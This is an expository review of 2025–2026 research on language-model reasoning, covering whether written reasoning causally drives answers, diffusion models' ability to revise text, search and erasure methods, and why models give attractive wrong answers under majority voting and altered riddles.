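A model may have settled on its answer long before writing it down. Boppana, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in the reasoning, they tried three ways of finding out which of four options the model would choose. A small network, called a probe, predicted the choice from the model's hidden states. A prompt forced the model to choose immediately. A second language model read the text so far and reported whether it pointed to an answer.

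On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe and the forced answers often revealed the final choice from the start, well before the second model could find it in the text. For example, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times when asked about the term "New World Order", although the probe had predicted its final choice with over 90 per cent confidence from the outset. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have needed the written reasoning there, while GPT-OSS showed a smaller difference between the two tests.

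Boppana and colleagues also counted reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses. These made up 2.0 per cent of steps when the probe was at least 90 per cent confident throughout, and 4.5 per cent otherwise. Second thoughts were thus more common when the model was unsure. Those that appeared when its answer was already settled are the most likely to have had no effect on it.

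On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 wrote second thoughts twice as often after a shift in the probe's prediction as elsewhere. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS they tended to come before the shift. The results also changed with the definition of a shift, so they don't show whether second thoughts cause the model to change its answer or reflect a change already made.

### Making the model continue from an error

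Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used the inserting test on questions that a model had already answered correctly. They altered one step of its reasoning, for example by changing a 2 to a 7, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. These are the percentages of continuations that ended in a wrong answer:

| Model | School word problems (GSM8K) | Knowledge questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) |
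|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma usually got the school problems right despite the error, so its answer barely depended on that written step. On the harder tasks, its answer depended far more on the text. The kind of error doesn't explain the difference, because the same kind, an altered number, led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on school problems and 64.5 per cent on a harder arithmetic task. But the BBH figure in the table is probably too high. People who checked a random sample attributed 24 per cent of Gemma's BBH continuations to the inserted error, compared with 44 per cent for the automatic labels. The order of the three tests stayed the same.

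R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, followed errors much less often on the harder tests. But a model can recover without writing a second thought, by carrying on with the right number. Jia and Mu had a language model separate these silent recoveries from explicit corrections, and the silent share ranged from 4 to 89 per cent depending on how they worded the instructions. The experiment therefore measures recovery reliably but not how much of it comes from written second thoughts.

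### Strong models that lose the question

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2026) inserted a whole passage of misleading reasoning into the text of 15 open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each passage came from the same model's reasoning about a different question. In one example, the model is solving $x=\sqrt{11-2x}+4$ when its text switches to carbon-14 dating. To recover, it has to return to the equation.

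All 15 models had solved the main set of mathematics questions in eight out of eight attempts. With the misleading passage, they solved them 74.9 per cent of the time on average. Some of the best models did very badly:

| Model | Average on mathematics tests, % | Recovery from the passage, % |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 |
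| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.1 | 87.8 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 |

These results suggest that a high test score doesn't guarantee recovery, but not that stronger models are generally easier to mislead. Over all 15 models, the correlation between the two columns is only about −0.2, and two very poor results account for much of it. On programming questions it is about −0.4, which is still modest for so few models.

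Training seems to matter more. Small models trained only on AM-Thinking-32B's correct solutions also became poor at recovering. Reinforcement learning then improved their recovery much more than their test scores. Li and Goyal suggest this is because reinforcement learning exposes a model to its own failed attempts.

The passage did the most damage at the start of the reasoning, where models usually restate the question. When Li and Goyal kept that first paragraph, average recovery rose above 83.5 per cent for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B. Many of the failures therefore came from losing track of the question rather than from failing to spot a mistake in a relevant calculation.

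The carbon-14 example also shows why counting second thoughts is misleading. After the switch, the model writes "Wait. Let me check my calculation", which is the right phrase for recovering, but it then checks the half-life of carbon-14 and continues with the wrong problem.

### Resampling from one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied the causal definition most directly. They chose ten mathematics problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. For every sentence, they had the model write on 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. They then measured

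$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T\not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when sentence $S$ stays, and $A'$ is the final answer when the model writes another sentence, $T$, in its place. The condition $T\not\approx S$ leaves out replacements that mean much the same. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero if they are identical. For the invented puzzle figures, 20 per cent success without the sentence and 80 per cent with it, the importance is

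$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}+0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx 0.83$$

A sentence that lowered success from 80 to 20 per cent would get the same score, so importance doesn't mean that a sentence helps.

Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, scored higher on average than calculations. A calculation often follows from an earlier plan, so a model that skips the calculation will probably write it soon afterwards.

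One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the first digit needs only three, and the answer is 19. The model's chance of success fell until the thirteenth sentence, where it set out to convert the number to decimal, and then rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$ and so has 19 binary digits. Because this conflicted with 20, the model checked its arithmetic twice, found no error, and finally identified the leading zero it had counted.

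Cutting the text at the thirteenth sentence and asking for an answer doesn't show the effect of this change of plan, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. A cutting test can therefore make a valuable change of plan look useless. Resampling can also underestimate a sentence's importance. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that reasoning models often write a removed idea again later, so removing it once may have little effect even if the idea is essential.

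### When a second thought helps

Useful second thoughts differ from decorative ones most clearly in that they come while the answer is still open. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each "wait" by whether it comes before or after the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, the model tends to reconsider or extend its reasoning, while afterwards it mostly double-checks or restates a result. Harder questions leave the answer open for longer, so how difficult a question is for a particular model matters a lot in these experiments.

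Second thoughts can also do harm. In *REIN* (2026), a model trained to reflect on its drafts corrected 82 of 747 wrong answers, or 11.0 per cent, and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones, or 0.9 per cent. If $a$ is the share of drafts that are right, $r$ the share of wrong drafts it repairs and $c$ the share of right drafts it spoils, reflection raises accuracy only if

$$(1-a)\,r>a\,c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad a<\frac{r}{r+c}$$

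With these rates, the limit is about 92 per cent, so reflection would lower the model's accuracy on questions that it already gets right more often than that. The rates vary between models and tasks, and Qwen3-8B still gained from second thoughts on Math500. But the formula fits a result in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which tested reflection on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Prompting a model to reflect on its answers helped most consistently on the hard questions and often did harm where most of its answers were already right.

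The base-16 example suggests that it also matters whether a check uses a new method. The model found its mistake by solving the problem a different way, and repeating the first method would probably have given 20 again. This is only one case, and none of these experiments systematically compares the two kinds of check.

### Text that resembles an argument

Some of these results support conclusion A, that the model produces text resembling an argument without having derived it. When DeepSeek-R1 goes through four options three times after its choice is settled, the text looks like deliberation but doesn't decide the answer, so it will mislead anyone who reads it as a record of how the model reached that answer.

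Written reasoning that doesn't affect the answer is poor evidence that the model reasoned, but the model may still have derived the answer. Gemma reached the right answers to school problems despite a false line in its text, so it must have relied on something else, such as the question, the earlier steps or a calculation in its hidden states.

Conclusion A doesn't hold in general, because on harder problems, changing what the model has written often changes its answer. This influence alone isn't good reasoning, since a model can also copy a false number from its text into its answer. A better sign is that the model responds differently to true and false steps, as OLMo-3 does when it writes "wait" nearly three times as often after an error. In the base-16 problem, changing course also led the model to the right answer, and it could correctly state the reason.

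## Models and methods that can revise earlier steps

Systems that can revise their text let researchers test whether models backtrack badly because they cannot change words they have already written. Some diffusion language models can change any word in a passage while generating it. Other methods combine an ordinary model with a program that stores the model's options or deletes parts of its text.

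Comparisons between diffusion and autoregressive models seldom isolate the effect of revision, though. A diffusion model can also fill in positions in any order, and it computes something at positions it hasn't written yet. Either could help it solve a puzzle even if it couldn't revise what it had written. So when a diffusion model beats an autoregressive one, the ability to revise may not be the reason.

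### How a diffusion model fills in a text

Most diffusion language models use masks, which are placeholders for missing tokens. In training, a program masks a random share of the tokens in a text, and the network predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate text, the program starts with a passage made entirely of masks. The network gives probabilities for every position, the program fills in one or a few positions, and the network predicts the rest again from the fuller text.

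A masked diffusion model doesn't have to write from left to right. It could write the solution to 3, 3, 8, 8 from the end, with "= 24" first, then "8 ÷ 1/3" in front of it, and the opening step last. But it can't revise what it has written. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) explains that once the program has filled a position, the token there stays fixed.

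Uniform diffusion does allow revision. It starts from random tokens instead of masks, and any token can change on any pass. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, works this way. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes the procedure:

- A program fills a "canvas" of 256 positions with random tokens.
- The network reads the whole canvas in both directions and gives probabilities for the token at every position.
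- Where the network is fairly sure, the program puts in a token drawn from those probabilities. It fills all other positions with new random tokens.
- The network runs again on the new canvas, and also receives a blend of its previous predictions.
- The loop ends when the most likely tokens are the same on two passes in a row and the average uncertainty is very low, or after 48 passes. It takes about 12 on average.

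"Fairly sure" has an exact meaning here. The program measures the uncertainty at each position by its entropy, $e=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$, which is zero when one token has all the probability. It ranks the positions from most to least certain and accepts the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}e_j\le 0.1$$

With entropies of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.90, it accepts four positions, because the first three add up to 0.08 and the first four to 0.38. The next pass can still replace any of the accepted tokens.

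However, once a canvas is finished, the program freezes it and starts another, so DiffusionGemma writes long texts from left to right, one block at a time. Its answers to the 2026 AIME averaged 6,445 tokens, or about 25 canvases. If it finds a wrong step in the second canvas while writing the tenth, it has to correct the step in new text, like any other model.

### An answer that changes from 9 to 8

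Within one canvas, a later calculation can correct an earlier word. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, asked the model how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. After four passes, its most likely answer was 9. Over the next three passes, it filled in the reasoning after the answer, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and the answer changed to 8, with much higher confidence. The correct answer is 8, since the squares run from 21² to 28². Counting 400 itself, which is 20², would give 9.

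In another test, the model continued a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but had to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the following terms, then replaced it with "Gold". An autoregressive model would have to keep that 3 in its hidden states or write it somewhere else.

Engels and colleagues also describe cases of "lock-in", however, in which the model settled on an answer before its reasoning was complete and then couldn't easily change it. This was common when a new answer would have had a different length, because all the words after it would have had to move. They suggest that the model may be able to correct an answer only if it stays uncertain about it until the reasoning is done. These are case studies, so they don't show how often revision succeeds or fails.

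The question about squares also puts a left-to-right model at an artificial disadvantage, because the model must give the answer first. If allowed to reason first, it can find the roots, count them, and then answer.

### Sudoku as a test

In Sudoku, a cell near the end of the grid can determine one near the beginning, so writing from left to right should be a handicap. Bertolani and colleagues tested several large models on Sudoku under the same protocol. Dream, a masked diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, solved 75 per cent of the puzzles, and LLaDA, another with 8 billion, solved 46 per cent. Qwen3-8B, an autoregressive model of similar size, solved 8 per cent. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B scored highest of the three, with 87 per cent, compared with 78 for Dream and 65 for LLaDA.

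These diffusion models can't change a token once they have filled it in, so revision can't be the reason for their success at Sudoku. Diffusion isn't enough by itself either, since Fast-dLLM and SDLM, which use diffusion only within blocks and write the blocks in order, solved 1 and 2 per cent of the puzzles. The models also differ in their training data, and Dream used about 1,200 times as much computation as Qwen3-8B to answer the school problems.

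He and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, training small models on each task. Besides Sudoku, they used Countdown with five numbers and Zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who owns what. They also gave an autoregressive model one of diffusion's advantages. At each step, its input included a mask for every remaining position, and the network predicted all of them together, with attention in both directions. The program then kept only the next token and discarded the rest. Ordinary multi-token prediction adds these extra targets only during training, but here the unwritten positions are also part of the computation during generation.

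| Method | New Sudoku grids, % valid | Sudoku puzzles, % correct | Zebra puzzles, % correct | Countdown, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, next token only | 27.4 | 5.5 | 54.7 | 2.6 |
| Left to right, with unwritten positions | 78.3 | 53.6 | 68.8 | 8.6 |
| Masked diffusion, random order | 40.5 | 12.1 | 26.6 | 17.9 |
| Masked diffusion, surest position first | 86.4 | 80.2 | 96.9 | 27.3 |

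The aid raised the score on Sudoku puzzles almost tenfold, although the model still wrote from left to right and could not revise what it had written. In Noci and colleagues' small Sudoku, for example, a 3 in a later cell determines the first cell. The network could compute that 3 at the later cell's mask and use the result, through attention, to fill in the first cell. They call such positions latent tokens because the network computes predictions there that it does not add to the text at that step.

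Extra room for computation doesn't explain the gain. On Sudoku grids with 36 rows, He and colleagues varied how many unwritten positions the network could use. More positions improved performance when training required the network to predict the tokens there, but hurt it when training scored only the next token.

They also removed the aid from the diffusion model, so that an unwritten position could read the tokens already in place but not the other unwritten positions. Both versions chose their own order. Without the aid, accuracy fell from 80.2 to 68.1 per cent on Sudoku puzzles and from 96.9 to 71.5 per cent on Zebra puzzles. Computation over unwritten positions therefore helps in both kinds of model, but it doesn't replace a good choice of order, because the aided left-to-right model was still well behind the best diffusion model on Zebra puzzles and Countdown.

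### When a free order hurts

Being able to write in any order helps a model only if it chooses a good order. On Zebra puzzles, a diffusion model that filled in positions in random order scored 26.6 per cent, about half the score of the plain left-to-right model. Filling in the positions it was most sure of first avoided this problem, but that rule can hurt performance on other tasks.

*The Flexibility Trap* (2026) compares diffusion models on reasoning problems when they choose their own writing order and when they must write from left to right. With one attempt per problem, the free order was competitive. Left-to-right writing gained more from additional attempts, and the problems the free order could solve were mostly a subset of those it could solve. Models given more freedom over the order could solve fewer problems in many attempts.

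One plausible reason is that a model that first fills in the positions it is surest of leaves the uncertain words for later, and those words may decide which way the argument goes. By the time the model reaches such a word, the text on both sides may allow only one choice. A left-to-right model has to choose the word before writing what follows, and different attempts can choose differently.

DiffusionGemma can also write from left to right, so the two modes can be compared using the same weights. With a written chain of thought, it scored higher from left to right than in diffusion mode on 19 of 20 benchmarks. It got 84.2 per cent against 69.1 per cent on the 2026 AIME, and 74.7 per cent against 67.4 per cent on a set of Putnam competition problems. Without a chain of thought, it did better from left to right on 18 of the 20.

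This doesn't prove that left-to-right order is better for mathematics. DiffusionGemma began as an autoregressive model, Gemma 4, and its developers tuned its diffusion mode for speed. With a chain of thought, it also wrote about 30 per cent more tokens in left-to-right mode than in diffusion mode, on average over seven of the benchmarks. But if being unable to revise earlier words were the main obstacle on such problems, one would expect the ability to revise 256 tokens at a time to make up for more of these disadvantages.

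### Being able to rewrite and knowing what to rewrite

More direct evidence comes from letting a model revise its finished answers. In *Sumi*, Ye, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter uniform diffusion model from scratch, rather than adapting an autoregressive one. On 30 questions from each of four tasks, they gave the model up to seven more passes over its finished answer, in which it could overwrite any part of the text.

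| Task | Revision steps that changed a token, % | Final tokens that differed, % | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 58 | 1.0 | 1 of 30 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 89 | 0.2 | 0 of 30 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 100 | 0.4 | 0 of 30 |
| Logical deduction | 100 | 0.1 | 0 of 30 |

The model kept overwriting tokens, but almost none of the overwrites lasted, and only one answer in 120 changed. It gets about two-thirds of the school problems wrong on the full test, so it had plenty to correct. The samples are small, and Ye, Kudo and their co-workers present the results as exploratory. Still, the results fit what the earlier deletion experiments suggested, that being able to rewrite helps a model only if it can recognise what is wrong and has a better alternative.

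DiffusionGemma's Sudoku results support the same conclusion. As released, it solved none of the puzzles, although it can revise every cell and used about 41 passes per attempt. After light fine-tuning on Sudoku, it solved 84.4 per cent in about 11 passes. It could revise just as freely before the fine-tuning, so the improvement came from what it had learned about the puzzle.

### Search run by an outside program

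A separate program can also keep track of alternative steps for an ordinary language model. The best-known example is Tree of Thoughts, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2023, before reasoning models existed. In the game of 24, their program prompted GPT-4 to propose possible next steps and stored the numbers that would remain after each one. It then prompted GPT-4 to assess whether those numbers could still make 24, kept the five most promising sets of numbers, and repeated the process from each.

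For 3, 3, 8, 8, such a program could store both the state after 3 × 8 and the state after 8 ÷ 3 separately. If one failed, the other would be unaffected, and the failed attempt would never appear in GPT-4's input. Yao and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved 74 per cent of a set of hard games this way, compared with 4 per cent when it wrote a single chain of thought.

The gain is large, but little of it can come from backtracking, because in this game the program never returned to a state it had dropped. If 8 ÷ 3 had not been among the best five, the program could not have gone back to it. Much of the gain came from extra attempts. When GPT-4 wrote 100 separate chains for each game, at least one was correct in 49 per cent of games. The rest probably came from judging partial solutions before going on. Yang and colleagues later found something similar in Countdown, where recognising bad steps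 helped far more than going back.

Tree of Thoughts shows that a model that writes one token at a time can be part of a system that keeps its unchosen options. The method changed neither GPT-4's weights nor how it generates text. However, someone has to decide in advance what counts as a step and how to store a state, which is easy for a puzzle with four numbers but hard for a legal argument.

### Training that erases and rewrites

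Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, built deletion into reinforcement learning. The "curse" is the idea that an early mistake spreads through everything written after it. The model writes in segments of 1,024 tokens. After each segment, a program measures how uncertain the model was while writing it, mainly by the average entropy, and compares this with other attempts at the same question. If the uncertainty is too high, the program erases the segment and the model rewrites it from the same starting point. This can happen up to five times, with a more lenient limit each time. After that, the segment stays.

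On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-8B averaged 21.5 per cent before this training and 44.8 per cent after it. The best of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods, which involve no erasing, brought the model to 41.4 per cent, so erasing added 3.4 points to a gain of about 20. These scores are far below the 70.8 per cent that Kang and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B, perhaps partly because responses here were limited to about 8,000 tokens.

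The score rose with the number of permitted erasures, from 41.9 per cent with one to 42.6 with three and 44.8 with five. Shorter segments of 512 tokens raised it slightly, to 45.2, and segments of 4,096 tokens lowered it to 42.3. These results support the view that catching problems early helps, but each erasure also gives the model another attempt, so extra computation may account for part of the gain.

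The method can erase only the current segment, so a mistake discovered later stays in the text. It also reacts to uncertainty rather than error, so it would keep a wrong first step such as 3 × 8 if the model were confident in it, and might erase a correct one such as 8 ÷ 3 if the model hesitated.

### How much the fixed order explains

Figures from He and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the order of writing matters in Sudoku puzzles, where the best diffusion model beats the plain left-to-right model by 74.7 points. Letting the left-to-right model use unwritten positions narrows the gap by 48.1 points, which leaves 26.6 for the order of writing. Taking the same aid away from the diffusion model lowers its score by only 12.1 points, which leaves 62.6 for the order of writing. The two estimates differ because the advantages overlap. Working out later cells in the hidden states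 makes it less useful to write those cells first, and vice versa.

By this estimate, the fixed order accounts for between a third and five-sixths of the gap on Sudoku puzzles, and between two-fifths and two-thirds on Zebra puzzles. These ranges probably overstate the effect of the order, since the models also differ in how they attend to earlier tokens and how they were trained. On mathematics and programming, where later steps mostly build on earlier ones, these comparisons show no penalty for writing from left to right.

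Masked diffusion can't revise its words either, so the inability to revise doesn't explain any of the gap in these puzzles. Where researchers did allow revision, it changed one answer in 120 for *Sumi* and added a few points for Qwen3-8B. A cleaner test would be to train one uniform diffusion model and run it twice, once free to overwrite any token and once with every accepted token frozen. Until someone does this, the evidence favours a narrower version of the critics' claim. Having to write in a fixed order handicaps models on problems whose early parts depend on later ones, but being unable to delete words explains little of why they backtrack badly.

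## Attractive wrong answers that many people give

Conclusion B also blames next-token prediction for wrong answers that sound right. These include three quite different mistakes:

| Kind | Question | Tempting answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehood | How much of their brains do people use? | A tenth | Practically all |
| Intuitive slip | A bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together. The bat costs one dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? | 10 cents | 5 cents |
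| Altered riddle | On Friday a cowboy arrives in a town. He spends three days there and leaves on Monday. How can that be? | His horse is called Friday | Three days after Friday is Monday |

A model can copy a common falsehood from its training text. An intuitive slip comes from the question itself, which leads people to the wrong number even if they have never seen that number before. When a riddle has been altered, the tempting answer is the right answer to the well-known version, which in this case is the one where the cowboy also leaves on Friday.

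### Myths, slips and riddles without a trick

The best-known test of common falsehoods is *TruthfulQA* (2021). The large models of the time answered it much less truthfully than people did, and its developers thought larger models were unlikely to solve the problem. Recent evidence is limited. In *TriEval* (2026), Llama 3 8B answered 12 of 30 such questions correctly and Mistral 7B answered 19, and all the models had the most trouble with widely repeated myths. Claude Haiku scored zero, but only because it wrote explanations where the scoring program required a single letter. This test used small models and few questions, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. People believe myths about psychology more readily than language models do, according to *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025).

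The bat-and-ball problem comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) defines this type of question as having a wrong answer that seems obvious and a single right answer that people can reach by reflection. If the ball costs $x$ dollars, the bat costs $x+1$, so $x+(x+1)=1.10$ and $x=0.05$. Ten cents is tempting because 1.10 splits into a dollar and ten cents, but then the bat would cost only 90 cents more than the ball.

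*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) found that GPT-3 made such slips much as people do, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided them. Some newer models hardly make them. In *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), people gave the intuitive wrong answer 41.1 per cent of the time on one version of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave it, GPT-5.6 Sol gave it once in 2,400 responses, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave it 25.5 per cent of the time. Sonnet 5 was probably imitating people who make the mistake, because the models were playing assigned characters and turning off its reasoning mode removed most of the slips.

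The bat-and-ball problem is so famous that the right answer is also common in text, so a model could score well on this test without calculating. Altered riddles avoid this difficulty because the answer a model could have memorised is now wrong.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 100 people:

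| | Original riddles, % correct | Altered riddles, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

Most people don't give the wrong answers that models give to altered riddles. Of the models' errors on these riddles, 90.8 per cent came from answering as if there were a trick. The wording encourages such answers, since many of the riddles still end with "How is this possible?" although there is nothing to explain. The models also ran without extended reasoning, so their scores may understate what they can do.

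### When more samples make the answer worse

A common remedy for unreliable answers is to sample many and take the most frequent one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this can work even if a model is right only 30 per cent of the time, provided that its wrong answers are scattered. An attractive wrong answer can defeat the method because many of the samples may agree on it.

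Suppose a model gives the right answer 35 per cent of the time, one particular wrong answer 55 per cent of the time, and other wrong answers the remaining 10 per cent.

| Samples | Vote picks the attractive wrong answer, % | Vote picks the right answer, % | Right answer appears at least once, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 35 | 35 |
| 10 | 69 | 19 | 98.7 |
| 100 | 98 | 1 | almost 100 |

The remaining votes are nearly all ties. The 98.7 per cent is $1-0.65^{10}$, the chance that the right answer appears at least once in ten samples. As the number of samples grows, the right answer will almost certainly appear among them but lose the vote. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves in general that if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that the vote picks the right one falls to zero as samples are added.

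*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) has a simple model of voting between different systems that also shows when this happens with repeated samples. Let $p$ be the chance of a right answer and $s$ the share of wrong answers that fall on the same attractive one. With enough samples, the attractive answer wins if

$$(1-p)\,s>p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad s>\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For $p=0.35$, the limit is 0.54. In the example, $s$ is 0.55/0.65, or 0.85, which is above the limit, so the vote fails. If a model is right more than half the time, no wrong answer can beat the right one when the number of samples is large enough.

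The model in this example already has a path to the right answer, which it takes about once in three attempts, but it has no way to recognise that answer as right. On a multiple-choice test, however, the right answer can also appear among the samples by luck. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, and concludes that the models collectively know the answers. But if each question has four options, 15 random guesses would include the right answer 98.7 per cent of the time. A better sign of an attractive wrong answer is that when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The models' majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5.

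Competition mathematics is a better test, because a guess is rarely right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took 16 samples per question from three reasoning models. The majority vote was right 78.4 per cent of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7 per cent of the time. When the vote was wrong, the samples included the right answer only 43 per cent of the time. Better recognition of right answers could therefore correct fewer than half of these errors, because in the rest none of the 16 samples was right.

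Ma and Zhang then generated eight more responses per question and replaced the answer chosen by vote if at least five agreed on a different one. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. When the model instead wrote programs and a computer ran them, their answers corrected 2.81 errors per 100 cases and introduced 0.67. Requiring six programs to agree corrected 2.59 and introduced none. Changing the method helped more than repeating it here, although the experiment doesn't show that running the code caused the improvement.

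### Three explanations and their predictions

There are three main explanations for why a model gives an attractive wrong answer. The first is that the answer has often followed similar words in the training text, which makes it likely. The second is that the model settles on its first answer and never returns to the alternatives. The third is that the model misses a changed or unstated condition and answers as if it were absent.

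They predict different results if researchers change how the model answers:

| Explanation | More room to reason | Same problem in fresh wording | Right answer listed as a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of frequent text | Helps only if the reasoning outweighs the pull | Helps | Helps little, because the familiar answer is usually listed too |
| Failure to revisit | Helps, because the model can return to other options | Makes no difference | Helps, because the missing option is in front of the model |
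| Failure to notice | Helps only if the model rereads the question | Helps if the condition becomes easier to see | Helps little, because the wrong answer fits the misread question |

The explanations can also combine. A familiar wording may be the reason why a model overlooks a changed condition.

### The same easy puzzle in new words

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the effect of fresh wording. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

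They can't. A meeting changes the difference between any two colours by 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to be the same colour, the difference between the other two colours must be zero, since neither would have any chameleons left. But the differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and steps of 3 can't bring any of them to zero.

The researchers then changed 13 to 15, which makes the puzzle trivial, since each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon. For the fresh wording, they used fans of three football clubs, two of which have 31 fans each. The logic is the same, but nothing in the text resembles the famous puzzle. These are the percentages of correct answers on 64 problems of this kind:

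| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version, familiar wording | Easy version, fresh wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine tested models did better with fresh wording. Failure to revisit doesn't explain this improvement, because the models write their answers the same way in both versions. But fresh wording removed only 15 to 36 per cent of each model's errors, so familiar wording can't explain all of them. On the 64 problems, o3 gave about three more correct answers with fresh wording.

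The models' solutions also contain traces of the original puzzles. On a larger set of 97 easy versions, 38 of o1's solutions included irrelevant or false material from the original, and 22 of these reached a wrong answer by almost exactly the original argument. In the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes", but its reason was that the usual proof of impossibility no longer works. That doesn't prove that the chameleons can all become one colour, and o1 missed the simple pairing that does.

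Fascendini and colleagues have evidence that points more specifically to memory. They gave each model the first 40 per cent of an original riddle and measured how closely it reproduced the rest. When a model had memorised the riddle better, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, and its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. If some riddles were simply harder than others, we would expect both odds to move in the same direction.

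### Should you walk to the car wash?

Early in 2026, many people posted chatbots' answers to a new trick question, which asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. There was no older riddle whose answer they could have repeated, so the error seems to come purely from overlooking this condition.

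Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested this on seven open-weight models. They varied the distance $d$ from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured

$$s(d)=\log p(\text{walk})-\log p(\text{drive})$$

which is positive when the model favours walking. They compared the car wash with a visit to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the distance is short. If the models took no account of the car wash, the two curves should be the same. If the need to bring the car settled the matter, $s$ should be negative at every distance.

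The car-wash curve was lower than the coffee-shop curve by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. Six of the seven models still favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The car wash affected their answers, but the short distance outweighed it.

GPT-OSS-120B was the exception, but its right answer was unimpressive because it had only a weak preference for walking to begin with. Its score was 0.9 even for a coffee shop 10 metres away. The car wash shifted the score by an average of −2.5, to about −1.6, or odds of roughly 5 to 1 for driving.

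The shift alone doesn't show that the need to bring the car affected these models' answers, since the words "car wash" may make "drive" more likely. A better test removes the condition and leaves almost everything else the same. Li and colleagues did this with 100 pairs of everyday questions. In one pair, the only difference is whether an object is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp.

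| | Condition present: action it requires, % | Condition removed: same action, % |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 |

The first three models usually changed their answer when the condition changed, so they can respond to unstated conditions. Llama 4 Scout did so less reliably, and its most frequent answer stayed the same in 58 of the 100 pairs. All four models also sometimes behaved as if a condition applied when it didn't, an error that a test of only car-wash questions would miss. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to select the questions.

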